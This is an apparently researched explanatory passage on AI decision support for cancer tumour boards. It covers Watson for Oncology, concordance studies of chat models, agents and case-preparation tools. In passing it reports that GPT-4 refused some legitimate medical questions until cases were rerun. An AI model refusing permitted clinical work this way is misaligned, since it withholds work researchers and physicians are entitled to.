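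Norden blamed Watson's training. One or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases, which were patients invented by doctors. For eight cancers, the number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian to 635 for lung. MSK reasonably defended the use of invented patients by saying that old records reflect old treatments. But the method meant that Watson's advice followed the preferences of a few doctors. At the time, IBM executives were telling customers that the advice came from real patients' data.

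Norden also wrote that the concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He thought a rigorous study would be commercially dangerous because IBM was already selling the product. IBM answered that it had released 11 updates in the past year and added national guidelines, and told HealthExec that the documents gave an out-of-date picture. The documents may well be out of date on some of the bad recommendations, but IBM's reply is a weaker answer to the complaint about the studies, because updates do not show whether patients did better.

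### MD Anderson, and the end of the product

By then, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had already shelved its own Watson adviser, which it began building with IBM in 2012 and on which it spent $62.1 million. The Cancer Letter reported in *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) that auditors found the hospital had bypassed the University of Texas's purchasing rules. The project had moved from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer, and planned pilots at two other hospitals never took place, according to Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system*.

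IBM stressed that this system was separate from Watson for Oncology. Its collapse is therefore not evidence about the quality of the advice Manipal received, but it does show how hard the preparatory work was. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that her team had spent countless hours trying to get Watson to read medical records, with their abbreviations, mistakes and personal shorthand.

It is easier to say when Watson for Oncology began than exactly when it ended. IBM sold much of its health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners in 2022. The products that InformationWeek's *Watson Health Sale Signals More Pragmatic AI for Healthcare* lists in the sale include medical databases and imaging software, but not the cancer adviser. Martin Kohn, a physician who had worked at IBM, had argued for a narrower job concerning a specific drug instead of recommending cancer treatments.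 "I was told I didn't understand," he said in Lohr (2023), in *What Ever Happened to IBM’s Watson?*

Hospitals had several reasons to lose interest. In Copenhagen, oncologists agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases, thought it relied too heavily on American studies and dropped the project. A doctor at Jupiter told IBM that the hospital could not use it for most cases. Updating it was slow, because MSK's doctors had to enter new literature and cases whenever practice changed. When Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand adapted it by adding the guidelines its oncologists used for stomach cancer, they saw little point in hearing their own advice repeated. It was hard for Watson to give advice that suited local practice and still told physicians something new.

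### What the physicians' review could catch

Physicians were good at noticing advice that did not fit their own setting. In South Korea, researchers found that the national insurer did not pay for the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer. Oncologists in Taiwan expected to adjust Watson's recommendations because their patients often receive lower doses. Physicians can catch such problems without any special understanding of the software, since they deal with insurers and doses every day.

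Doctors could sometimes catch subtler errors too. Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, noticed that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. The supporting study it displayed was of patients whose cancer had spread there. Kang knew enough about breast cancer to see the mismatch, but he could not find out from Watson why it had recommended the drug. A board with three minutes for the case might have read only the study's title and missed the problem.

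The source of the advice was much harder to see. A physician at Jupiter told patients that they were getting "a worldwide consultation", when they were getting the views of a small group of doctors in New York. Checking the advice against a patient's record would not have corrected that belief, because each recommendation could look sensible on its own. Correcting it required asking how IBM had trained the system, and the people who asked were mostly journalists.

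Physician review was weakest in the hospitals that most needed Watson's advice. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Their patients may well have been better off, since the alternative was a generalist with little or no cancer training. But a physician who accepts every suggestion adds little protection against a dangerous one. Somashekhar and colleagues had suggested that Watson might be especially helpful at centres with few experts, but those centres are also the least able to recognise its mistakes.

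Less experienced physicians seem to have relied on Watson's advice. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, a study of breast cancer cases, oncologists new to the field chose one of Watson's options 75.5% of the time without its help and 95.3% with it. Among specialists, the figure was 87.9%. These percentages measure only agreement with Watson, so they don't show whether its advice made the newcomers' decisions better or worse.

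MSK answered criticism by saying that treatment decisions ultimately required the physician's judgement. Price's objection to relying on physicians in place of evidence applies here, because neither the United States nor South Korea required a clinical trial before IBM sold the system to hospitals. When STAT investigated in 2017, IBM had not completed any study of how the system affected patients.

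### How a generalist model would differ

Watson for Oncology was a narrow system, despite its publicity. In 2018 it covered 13 cancers, used a fixed set of facts about the patient and selected from treatments its trainers had considered. Coiera suspected that it was essentially a statistical classifier, a program that sorts patients into groups and assigns treatments to them. In principle, IBM could have tested it one cancer at a time. Watson shows that a product can go untested even when testing is feasible, which offers little reassurance about models that are harder to test.

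A generalist model would remove some of the practical obstacles. It could read Ruth's referral letter, shorthand included, and use the fact that she sews for a living even if no form had a box for it. It would also cover rare tumours that nobody had trained it on, though a board would have less reason to trust it there. Its preferences would come from a huge and mostly undisclosed collection of text instead of a few doctors in New York, so they might be broader but would be harder to trace.

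A generalist model would also make different errors. Watson's supporting studies were real, even when they concerned the wrong patients. A generalist model could give Kang the explanation he wanted, in fluent prose and with a reference, but he would have to check whether the study existed before judging whether it applied.

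## Chat models compared with tumour board decisions

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hospitals could repeat the Watson comparison at almost no cost. A physician pasted a case into the chat window, asked for a treatment plan and compared the answer with the board's decision. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of this kind from 2023 to 2025, covering 3,845 patient cases. Of these studies, 29 compared the model with a real board.

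### Results by cancer type

Concordance varied widely, both between cancers and within them:

| Cancer | Agreement | Weak spots |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 80–94% with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 16–50% with older models | Genetic testing, some targeted drugs |
| Prostate | 93% | |
| Kidney | | 12.9% for invasive procedures |
| Head and neck | 72–96% for the first treatment | 38% for second-line treatment |
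| Lung | 76% | |
| Brain and nervous system | 76% | Too much treatment in borderline cases |
| Sarcoma | 20–60% in complex cases | Radiotherapy |
| Gynaecological | About 88% for a single model | |

Models did best on common cancers with detailed guidelines, but the set-up mattered too. The 94% for breast cancer comes from a preprint in which GPT-4o received structured prompts and the hospital's own protocols. In another study, GPT-4 reached 78% and Claude 2 reached 86%, and giving Claude 2 the American guidelines added only three percentage points. In gynaecological cancers, a group of DeepSeek-R1 models playing different specialists reached 98%.

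Agreement fell when a case was rare or complicated, or when no guideline clearly covered it. Konzmann and colleagues call this a "complexity gap". Boards are most useful in difficult cases, so a model that matches them only on routine patients would mostly confirm decisions that nobody disputes. However, the pattern comes from comparing studies that used different models, prompts and scoring methods. Testing an old model on sarcoma and a new one on breast cancer, for example, would produce a gap even if both cancers were equally hard. The reviewers say that the complexity gap still needs to be tested by varying the difficulty of cases within one study.

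In neuro-oncology, ChatGPT-4 agreed with experts on clear-cut cases of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. In intermediate cases, it tended to recommend treatment, including for old or frail patients whom the experts might only have monitored. *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, another recent systematic review, also mentions overtreatment of frail patients, along with occasional life-threatening recommendations.

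A board that knew about this tendency could allow for it more easily than for scattered mistakes, but the concordance figure does not show it. At 76% concordance, the model disagrees with the board on 24 patients in 100. It might recommend too much treatment for all 24, or too much for 12 and too little for the other 12.

### How good the studies were

Konzmann and colleagues also rated the studies on ten points, using their own scheme, which nobody else has validated. Fourteen studies let the judges know which recommendations came from the model, and only eight reported hiding this. Fewer than half used a realistic mix of easy and hard cases, and concordance was higher in studies that selected simpler cases. Only four systematically separated serious disagreements from minor ones.

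Nine studies repeated their questions to see whether the model's answers changed. In a study of 362 breast cancer patients, only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent. In a study of head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. When a model's answers vary as much as ChatGPT's did, the results of a study that asks each question only once depend partly on chance.

None of the 31 studies measured whether a model saved time or money, although this is one of the main reasons for wanting one.

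### How much agreement is chance

If a board recommended surgery for 80 of 100 patients, a program that printed "surgery" for everyone would reach 80% concordance without reading any records.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that many of these studies report, corrects for this. It starts from the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their usual mix of recommendations but assigned them to patients at random. It then gives the share of the remaining cases in which they really did agree:

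κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The program that always prints "surgery" gets 0, because its actual agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 80%.

The lung cancer result in the table, from a thoracic tumour board, had a kappa of 0.59. Putting this and the 76% agreement into the kappa formula gives 0.59 = (0.76 − c) / (1 − c), so c, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.17 / 0.41, or about 41 of every 100 cases. The model matched the board in 35 of the other 59, the cases in which it could show some skill.

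Kappa is more informative than percentage agreement, but its simple form counts all disagreements equally. It also depends on how finely the researchers divide the possible recommendations.

### Van and Hyderabad

Most of the studies in the review used past cases. In a prospective study, researchers collect cases as the board meets, which makes it harder to pick ones that favour the model.

Dogan, Bartin and colleagues (2025), in *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards*, compared GPT-4o's treatment plans with a tumour board's for 100 patients at a hospital in Van, eastern Turkey. A physician who had not attended the board meeting and did not know its decision prepared a file for each patient. The researchers uploaded the file to GPT-4o and asked for a treatment plan. They sorted the model's and the board's plans into nine categories, such as surgery, further tests and neoadjuvant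 treatment (treatment before surgery). The board did not see the model's answers.

The paper wrongly reports a concordance of 76.4%. Its table of decisions shows that the model and the board chose the same category for 84 of the 100 patients. The 76.4% is the kappa of 0.764 written as a percentage. Chance agreement from the same table is about 32%, which gives a kappa of (0.84 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or about 0.76. The error understates how often the model agreed with the board, and at least one later study has repeated it. The paper also gives two figures for agreement in an earlier study of 405 patients, 92.4% in the text and 72% in the summary table.

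In eight of the 16 mismatches, the board recommended neoadjuvant treatment and the model recommended surgery without it. One of these eight patients had pancreatic cancer that had grown into blood vessels, and the board considered the tumour inoperable. Among the other mismatches, the board chose surgery for a stomach tumour because it was causing an obstruction, while the model suggested neoadjuvant treatment. The board also recommended surgery for a giant polyp in the lower colon, for which the model suggested follow-up.

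Dogan and colleagues attribute most of the mismatches to individual circumstances that the model did not account for, such as other illnesses and quality of life. This explanation does not fit some of their examples very well. For instance, whether a tumour has grown into a blood vessel is an ordinary medical finding that should have been in the file.

The Hyderabad study covered more kinds of cancer and scored the answers more finely. A board at an Indian cancer hospital and ChatGPT assessed the same 106 cases, from 21 tumour sites, in parallel, according to *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* (ESMO Daily Reporter, European Society for Medical Oncology, 2026). A full match on the main clinical question scored two points, a partial match one and a mismatch none.

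The model fully agreed with the board in 54.7% of cases, partly agreed in 33% and disagreed completely in 12.3%. Its mean score was 1.42 out of 2, or 71% of the maximum, which is higher than the rate of full agreement because partial agreement earned one point.

In 35 cases, the model's recommendation partially matched the board's. Evaluators preferred the model's recommendation in 21 of these and the board's in 14. This is mildly encouraging for the model, but if either preference were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten.

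Agreement was highest on the aim of treatment, such as whether to try for a cure, with a full match in 84.6% of cases. It was lowest on the choice of drugs and on further tests. This pattern probably explains much of the difference between the two hospitals. In Van, the researchers counted "neoadjuvant treatment" as a match whatever the treatment was, so they were scoring something close to the general direction of care.

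*Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, a 2026 study of pancreatic cancer at a Chinese hospital, is a more extreme example. It found that the model and the team agreed on broad categories in 119 of 125 cases (95.2%), including all 22 patients with metastatic disease. The authors warn that the stage of the cancer, and whether a surgeon can remove it, already largely determine the direction of treatment. A model given the stage therefore has little room for error in such broad categories.

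Excluding cases can also raise the agreement rate. In *ChatGPT's Gastrointestinal Tumor Board Tango*, an early study of GPT-3.5, the model gave patient-specific advice in 81% of cases and matched the board's overall strategy in 83% of those. In the other 19%, it gave only general information about the cancer. A board would probably count these as failures, which would lower the agreement rate to about 67% (0.83 × 0.81).

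### Sarcoma

Sarcomas are rare cancers of bone, muscle, fat and other connective tissue. They have many subtypes, and most hospitals see few cases, so outside advice would be especially welcome.

Konzmann and colleagues describe a ring trial in which 21 sarcoma centres worked on the same cases independently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 frequently failed to match the experts' consensus and often made up clinically inaccurate alternatives. Even with selected images, the models did not reach the level of a board that could examine the full series of scans. The review does not report how often the centres agreed with each other. If they often disagreed, which would not be surprising for such rare tumours, even an excellent model would have disagreed with many of them.

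Dehdab, Afat and colleagues (2026), in *When AI joins the table*, got better results with GPT-4o at one centre in Tübingen, Germany. They gave the model the letters physicians had written to register 138 patients for the sarcoma board. Two sarcoma experts scored its recommendations against the board's on five criteria. The average score was 0.81 out of 1, but the order or timing of treatment was wrong in 23% of cases. The model also chose an unsuitable regimen in 28% of the 64 cases in which the experts assessed the chemotherapy.

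GPT-4o's highest score, 0.89, was for taking into account the patient's circumstances, such as earlier treatments and other illnesses. Dogan and colleagues concluded the opposite. One likely reason is that the prompt told GPT-4o to look for these details in the letter before recommending anything. Another is that a letter written for a tumour board tends to mention the circumstances its writer considers important.

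Ammo, Guillaume and colleagues in Aachen asked five specialists to rate GPT-4o's advice on five invented cases, using a scale of 1 to 5 (*Evaluating ChatGPT-4o as a decision support tool in multidisciplinary sarcoma tumor boards*, 2025). The average was 3.76, or 75.2% of the maximum, which Konzmann and colleagues list as an effectiveness of about 75%. This percentage reflects the specialists' ratings, not concordance, and because the lowest possible rating is 1, advice that every specialist completely rejected would still score 20%.

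The two surgeons rated the advice 4.48 on average, while the radiation oncologist rated it 2.68. The study had only one radiation oncologist, who may simply have been a strict rater. But specialists may also be better at seeing faults in their own field. If so, a board would overrate the model's radiotherapy advice when its radiation oncologist is away.

### Rating the advice instead of matching it

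Most of these results come from models that are now old. GPT-4o, used in Van, Tübingen and Aachen, came out in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 came out the same year. The Hyderabad researchers used either GPT-4 (March 2023) or GPT-5 (August 2025), and their mean score combines the two. According to *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026), the thoracic study used GPT-3.5, which is almost four years old.

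That paper's own experiment used GPT-5-Thinking and a DeepSeek reasoning model on 100 consecutive lung cancer cases at a hospital in Split, Croatia. Two lung oncologists from other hospitals graded the board's decision and both models' recommendations, all unlabelled, from 1 to 5, so the board's decision was not assumed to be correct.

GPT-5's average grade was 4.90 in the first 50 cases and 4.79 in the second 50, compared with 4.14 and 4.34 for the board. The board knew about the comparison only during the second 50 cases, and its grades did not change significantly.

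The result is fragile because the two oncologists often disagreed. Before settling on a joint grade, they gave the board the same grade in only 30.7% of cases, with a kappa of 0.17. One gave it an average of 4.26 and the other 3.30, a larger difference than the one between GPT-5 and the board. In Tübingen, where the experts had written rules for each score, their kappa was 0.95.

The comparison also favoured the models in other ways. The board received one overall grade, while each model's grade was the average of separate grades for radiology, pathology and treatment. GPT-5's answers ran to about 1,400 tokens, or roughly 1,000 words, so the graders could probably guess which answers came from a model. The authors accept that a long checklist may score well on this kind of scale.

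GPT-5's treatment advice or overall usefulness was graded 2 or lower in three of the 100 cases, and DeepSeek's in 16. In one of these cases, a model recommended the immunotherapy drug nivolumab for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot without discussing the risk. When the cancer's stage was uncertain, the models tended to recommend aggressive treatment without first suggesting a test to confirm the stage. Ruth would have been at risk of this error because her treatment depended on whether the spot in her liver was cancer.

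*Exploring Large Language Models for Specialist-level Oncology Care* (Palepu, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) tested AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, on 50 invented breast cancer cases and compared its plans with those of individual physicians. AMIE did better than internal medicine trainees and oncology fellows, who are training as cancer specialists, but worse than fully qualified oncologists. This suggests that such a system would be more useful to a hospital without specialists than to a well-staffed board, though invented cases are usually tidier than real ones.

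### Results with this year's models

de Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 72 real cases from a private clinic in Brazil. Some of the systems could search the medical literature and divide the work among several AI agents, but this helped some models and made others worse.

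For each case, a language model given the oncologists' actual decisions wrote a list of criteria. Each criterion was worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for undesirable advice. A model then marked the answers against these criteria. The score was the points earned divided by the maximum. The best system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.594.

The 59% reflects points gained and lost, not the share of its recommendations that were right, so a dangerous answer can score the same as an incomplete one. Suppose a case is worth 20 points. An answer that leaves out a useful test and a follow-up scan, together worth eight points, gets 12 points, or 0.6. An answer that includes everything but loses eight points for adding a drug that could kill the patient gets the same score.

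The study provides better evidence of a complexity gap, because it used the same models and scoring for every stage of the disease. The average score was 0.545 for stage I, 0.481 for stage II, 0.441 for stage III and 0.534 for stage IV. With only 18 patients in each group, the differences may be partly chance, but the models scored lowest on stage III rather than on the most advanced cancers. Stage III often requires physicians to combine drugs, surgery and radiotherapy in the right order, which gives them more decisions to disagree on. The pancreatic study is consistent with this, since agreement was complete for metastatic disease and lowest for tumours that surgeons could remove.

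An oncologist also checked every claim in ten answers from a system built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the better performers. The answers contained 75 errors, including 15 incorrect recommendations and 12 missing ones. In another 17 places the recommendation was right but the reason for it was wrong. Two references did not exist, and 12 others did not support the claim.

The check took an average of one hour and 35 minutes per case, long enough for the English colorectal team that Soukup and colleagues filmed to discuss about 30 patients. Producing a recommendation in Split cost less than one US cent. A board would not need to verify every sentence, but at these rates the physician's time accounts for almost the entire cost of keeping a physician in the loop.

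*OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models. The benchmark contains 611 cases from YouTube recordings of 219 tumour board meetings. In the harder of its two tasks, a model receives a summary of the case and the slides shown at the meeting, then has to simulate the whole discussion and reach a conclusion. Another language model compares this conclusion with the real board's and scores it from 1 to 5. Of the 14 models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, at 2.78.

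In the other task, the model answers a question someone asked a specialist during the meeting. The researchers ran this task only on nine models that anyone can download. The best score was 3.43. Depending on the model, between 5.6% and 43.5% of answers contained a critical error.

The Van study compared one category per patient, while OpenTumorBoard compares drugs, surgery, next steps and clinical trials together, so the score of 2.78 does not show that current models are worse than GPT-4o was in Van. OpenTumorBoard's cases also took a median of 17 minutes to discuss, several times longer than an ordinary case in England, so they were probably harder or chosen for teaching. The scores are also provisional, because Li and colleagues have not yet checked whether clinicians would give similar ones.

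Models that wrote longer discussions tended to score higher. Li and colleagues take this as support for sustained reasoning. Longer discussions may also score higher because they are more likely to mention something the board decided.

### What a match leaves open

The boards in Van, Hyderabad and Split made their decisions without seeing the model's advice, so these studies cannot show whether it would have helped them.

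Scoring a model by concordance also assumes that the board is correct. Suppose that each patient has one right treatment and a board finds it for 90 of 100 patients. A perfect model would reach only 90% concordance, while a model that copied all the board's decisions, including its mistakes, would reach 100%. The graders in Split and Hyderabad sometimes preferred the model's advice, which gives some reason to think that this matters in practice.

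Patients do not always receive the treatment a tumour board recommends. In *Breast Cancer Multi‐Disciplinary Team Meetings in a Resource‐Constrained System*, a South African study, patients received the recommended treatment in 88% of cases. A model that perfectly predicted the treatment each patient received would therefore have disagreed with the board in about one case in eight.

Mismatches differ greatly in how much harm they could do. A surgeon will almost certainly notice if a model recommends surgery for an inoperable pancreatic tumour. But if it recommends follow-up for a polyp that should be removed, nothing seems wrong until the next examination, and by then the patient may have cancer. A concordance study counts each error as one mismatch. A match can also hide a dangerous error, because two plans can both start with chemotherapy while one includes a drug that the patient's heart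 could not tolerate.

Finally, someone has to prepare each case for the model. Medical students wrote the summaries in Brazil, and Dogan and colleagues excluded patients with incomplete information. The cases in Split were closer to practice, with reports that were sometimes incomplete or out of order, but the models still worked from radiologists' and pathologists' written reports instead of the scans and tissue. Some models in the studies that Konzmann and colleagues reviewed did not detect when an important fact was missing, such as whether a woman with breast cancer had been through menopause.

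Ruth's case shows how much a model's recommendation can depend on this preparation. If her file said only "small spot in the liver", a cautious model might suggest another scan and an aggressive one might suggest chemotherapy. If the file added "unchanged for four years", almost any model would recommend surgery, as the board did. To write those four words, the radiologist had to find the old scan and compare it with the new one.

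## Systems that prepare the case and brief the board

Some newer systems do part of the preparation that people did for the chat models. They measure tumours, search guidelines, fill in the board's form or set out possible treatments, and physicians still make the decision. Derraz and colleagues suggested a similar role, in which a board receives a model's output as information.

### An agent that calls other software

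Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, describe an AI agent, a language model that plans steps and calls other software to carry them out. It is built around GPT-4 and works through a case in four steps:

1. A user enters a description of the patient and several questions.
2. GPT-4 decides which tools it needs and can call up to ten. One outlines a tumour on a scan, so that a calculator can work out whether it has grown. Another estimates from a microscope image whether the tumour has certain genetic changes. Others write a report on a scan, search the web and the medical literature, or look up drugs in OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations.
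3. GPT-4 splits the questions into as many as 12 smaller ones and searches about 6,800 guidelines and other medical documents for each. The search first picks the 40 passages closest in meaning. A second model then keeps the ten most relevant, because a passage stating that a drug is not approved can look very similar to a question about which drug is approved.
4. GPT-4 outlines an answer, notes what information is missing and writes the answer with citations. It then checks its statements once against the passages it found.

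The researchers tested the agent on 20 invented patients, mostly with cancers of the digestive system, using real scans and tissue images. Before seeing any answers, experts listed 109 things the answers should contain, such as a specific combination of drugs. The agent's answers contained 95 of them (87.2%), compared with 33 (30.3%) for GPT-4 without tools or search.

This measures completeness, although the paper's abstract calls it "decision-making accuracy". An answer could contain every expected item and also a dangerous one. Some of the gap also reflects missing facts rather than a lack of skill, since GPT-4 could not open the images without its tools.

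The agent's answers contained 245 statements that the clinicians could assess. They judged 223 correct, 16 wrong and six potentially harmful, for example because the recommended treatment was unsuitable. Each patient's answer had about 12 statements, so the six potentially harmful ones could have affected as many as six of the 20 patients. Of the 257 citations, 194 supported their statement, 59 were irrelevant and four contradicted it.

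The agent also failed to use a needed tool in eight of 64 instances. Such omissions are hard to spot because the finished answer does not show which measurements the agent skipped. An earlier version of the study, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agents for Clinical Decision Making in Oncology* (2024), found only one such failure in 11 cases and a completeness of 94%. The later figures come from so few patients that they could easily change again.

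The four clinicians who judged the answers had co-written the paper and knew the answers came from the agent. A radiologist had chosen one or two image slices for each patient, so the agent did not have to search a full scan. When GPT-4 refused to answer a medical question, the researchers reran the case until it answered. Ferber and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, which seems fair.

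### Narrow tools under a general model

Ferber and colleagues doubted that a single large model, even if it could one day read scans, tissue images and text without help, would match specialised software at tasks such as predicting rare mutations or measuring a tumour to the millimetre. Developers would also have to retrain parts of such a model as guidelines changed, whereas they can update the agent just by adding new documents. Many organisations hold enough data to build one tool, but none holds all the data needed for the large model.

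Their other reason was that an all-purpose model is hard to get approved, for which they cite Derraz and colleagues. Developers of an agent can test, update and seek approval for each tool separately.

This solves only part of the problem. Approval of a tool that measures tumours covers the measurement, but not GPT-4's decision to use the tool, the images it sends or the treatment it then recommends, which matters most to the board. Errors can also accumulate. If an answer depends on five steps and each is independently right 97% of the time, all five are right in only about 86% of cases (0.97⁵). Ferber and colleagues also suggest that the agent could create new tools when none exists, and those would have no approval.

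The separate tools do give physicians something to check. For two patients, the written description and the tissue image gave conflicting evidence about a mutation. The agent pointed out the conflict, recommended a genetic test and described the treatment options for either result. A pathologist at a board could continue the discussion without knowing how GPT-4 works. But the user had prompted the agent to run the tool in both cases, so these cases do not show that it would have found the conflict without the prompt.

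### A form, a transcript and a set of plans

Three systems help physicians in different ways. *Evaluation of ONCOTIMIA* (Lorenzo, Montaña-Méndez and colleagues, 2026) describes software that fills in a board's form. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (Dhiman, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built in Hull, England, that listens to the meeting. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents software, from a Beijing hospital and the company Medlinker, that sets out several possible plans.

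| System | Works from | Produces | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncotimia | Clinical records | A completed lung cancer form | 10 invented patients |
| Hull system | A recording of the meeting | A transcript and breast cancer treatment suggestions | 6 cases in simulated meetings |
| MedGPT Clinical Explorer | A case summary | Several lung cancer plans, each with conditions | 40 real cases and 250 physicians |

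Oncotimia has the most limited task, which is filling in the form. For each part, it finds the relevant passages in the patient's records and has a language model fill in the fields. Users can trace each field back to its source passages. The best of six models filled in 80% of fields correctly, and most of the six took about 20 seconds per form.

Lorenzo and colleagues, who all work for the company that makes Oncotimia, did not break down the errors by type, which matters because a wrong mutation could lead to the wrong drug, while a wrong smoking history may do little harm. They list 15 core fields, so about three would be wrong at 80% accuracy. The test records were probably also easier than real ones, since a language model wrote them and a second model checked them for contradictions before an oncologist reviewed them.

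The form's design can make an error worse. Answers in the first block determine which other blocks appear. For example, a patient with an earlier cancer gets a block of questions about it. If the model overlooks that cancer, the form omits those questions and still looks complete to the board.

The Hull system runs on one small computer, so recordings and patient data need not leave the hospital. It transcribes the discussion, separates the cases and removes the treatment decision. It then finds the five most relevant passages in national guidelines and suggests treatments.

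With the settings that made the fewest word errors on average, the transcription recovered 28% of the clinical terms in one recording and 58% in the other. Cutting out silences slightly improved the word error rate in the first recording but lowered the share of clinical terms recovered, from 31% to 22%. The word error rate counts "the" and the name of a drug equally, so a transcript can score better while becoming less useful to a physician.

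For the treatment suggestions, the model answered yes, no or "not enough information" for each of 66 possible interventions in each of the six cases. It was right 83.6% of the time if "not enough information" counted as no. But the experts had marked only about one in nine interventions as yes, so a program that always answered no would have scored about 89%. The model identified 32% of the interventions marked yes, compared with 14% for ChatGPT-5.2.

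Some of the apparent errors may have been reasonable advice. When the models wrote their suggestions as ordinary text, experts judged 47% to 78% of the additional interventions clinically appropriate, depending on the model and prompt. Dhiman and colleagues also point out that a transcript contains only what people say, so a model working from it has no information about a scan that the people in the room looked at but did not describe.

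They also asked two coordinators and 12 clinicians in Hull what they wanted. The coordinators described spending several days collecting information from hospital systems that do not communicate, then copying it into the official cancer register. They were most interested in transcription, summaries and records of decisions. The clinicians also wanted guideline-based recommendations and help finding clinical trials.

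Larger organisations are also working on case preparation. Stanford Health Care is piloting a Microsoft tool whose agents collect and summarise records for tumour boards, according to *Stanford taps Microsoft to streamline cancer case prep* in Becker's Hospital Review. Mayo Clinic has run the tool on past patients' records in an exploratory study, *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator for Tumor Board*. *Exploring the Future of AI in Clinical Collaboration* (Li, Hall and colleagues, 2026) studied case preparation as a problem of human–computer interaction and received an honourable mention at the CHI conference in April.

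### What physicians did with conditional plans

MedGPT Clinical Explorer is meant for a physician who is waiting for a board or cannot convene one quickly. It produces what Wang and colleagues call a conditional strategy, which lists possible treatments, the conditions each requires before it can go ahead, and what to do if they are not met.

One of their examples is a 68-year-old whose lung cancer seemed to have returned after surgery. The patient also had scarred lungs and needed constant oxygen, so radiation could do irreversible harm. The software ranked cautious local radiotherapy first, with more intensive treatment as an option if tests showed that the patient could tolerate it and gentler palliative treatment as the fallback. The plan also called for a biopsy if the risk was low, because the patient could avoid the more aggressive treatment if the cancer had not returned.

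In the main experiment, 250 physicians from 98 institutions each wrote plans for nine cases. They had only the case summary for three cases, reference material found by a search system for another three, and the software's full output for the other three. For each case, a panel of 20 senior physicians had set six requirements for a good plan without seeing the software's answers. Each plan received a score from 0 to 100 for how well it met these requirements.

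The average scores were 53.4 without help, 61.1 with the reference material and 66.3 with the software's plans. The reference material alone could therefore account for 7.7 of the 12.9 points gained with the plans. The remaining 5.2 points are better evidence for the conditional format than the full gain is, because both kinds of help drew on the same knowledge base. Scores improved most for describing alternative treatments and the conditions for choosing them.

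Wang and colleagues also had the software write plans in the physicians' format. These were shorter than the average plan by physicians who had its help, but scored 19 points higher. By this measure, much of what the software offered did not reach the physicians' plans. The physicians may have overlooked useful points, or sensibly left out points they disagreed with or thought too obvious to write down. The researchers did not record what the physicians read, accepted or rejected, so the study cannot show which explanation is right.

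AI models scored the plans, and a plan could evidently omit something a physician needed without losing points. When the researchers deleted targeted content from some plans, the average score fell by only 0.66 points, and the score rose in 15 of 36 comparisons. The team had also used all the cases while developing or evaluating the software, so results on new patients could be worse.

The conditions in the plans were not always reliable either. The researchers created 48 scenarios by changing facts in existing cases and checked whether the plans adapted. The plans met all the requirements in 13 scenarios, had at least one clear gap in 12, and needed a clinician's review in 23. A gap could mean that the plan goes ahead with a treatment whose precondition has failed.

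### What to show, and when

Because a summary looks like a list of facts, board members may not notice that a person or an AI system chose which ones to include. A recommendation is easier to recognise as an opinion, and an oncologist who disagrees with it will probably object. A summary may therefore be less cautious than it seems, even though it leaves the conclusion to the board.

Listing several treatments makes it easier to see that there is a choice, but the list takes longer to read. MedGPT Clinical Explorer generates five candidate plans and lists the standard treatment separately. A physician preparing a case has time to read all of this, but a board with three minutes per patient does not. Coiera's objection to counting Watson's "for consideration" options as matches also applies to systems that offer several treatments.

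It matters whether physicians see the software's plan before or after making their own, because people may settle on the first plausible plan they see. Wang and colleagues let physicians read the software's plans first. At Manipal, the board decided before seeing Watson's advice. Neither study compared the two orders, so they can't show which leads to better decisions.

Whether a board should see the software's output before or after its own discussion probably depends on what the software provides. A summary is useful only if the board has it before the discussion starts. A recommendation can wait until the members have committed to a plan, and any disagreement is then informative, but it requires a second discussion. At 76% agreement, the rate in the thoracic study, a board that sees 20 patients an hour would have about five of these every hour.

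Citations let physicians check advice, but only if they have time to open them. Ferber and colleagues' agent gave about 13 citations per patient. Checking them at one minute each would take longer than four average discussions at the English colorectal board. About a quarter of the citations did not support the text, so an unchecked citation should not reassure a physician much.

Software could also show the board similar past patients instead of giving advice. University of Michigan's *AI powered smart patient retrieval could transform tumor board decision making* (2026) describes an article in which researchers support this idea but warn that patients a model rates as similar may differ in clinically important ways. The outcomes can mislead as well. If physicians gave a gentle treatment mainly to frail patients, those patients may have died sooner because of their frailty rather than the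 treatment. The researchers suggest first excluding patients who don't meet strict clinical criteria, then looking for similar ones among the rest.

### Facts that drop out of a summary

Suppose a model summarises Ruth's records before the board discusses chemotherapy. It describes her tumour, scans and affected lymph nodes correctly but leaves out a cardiologist's letter about her heart trouble.

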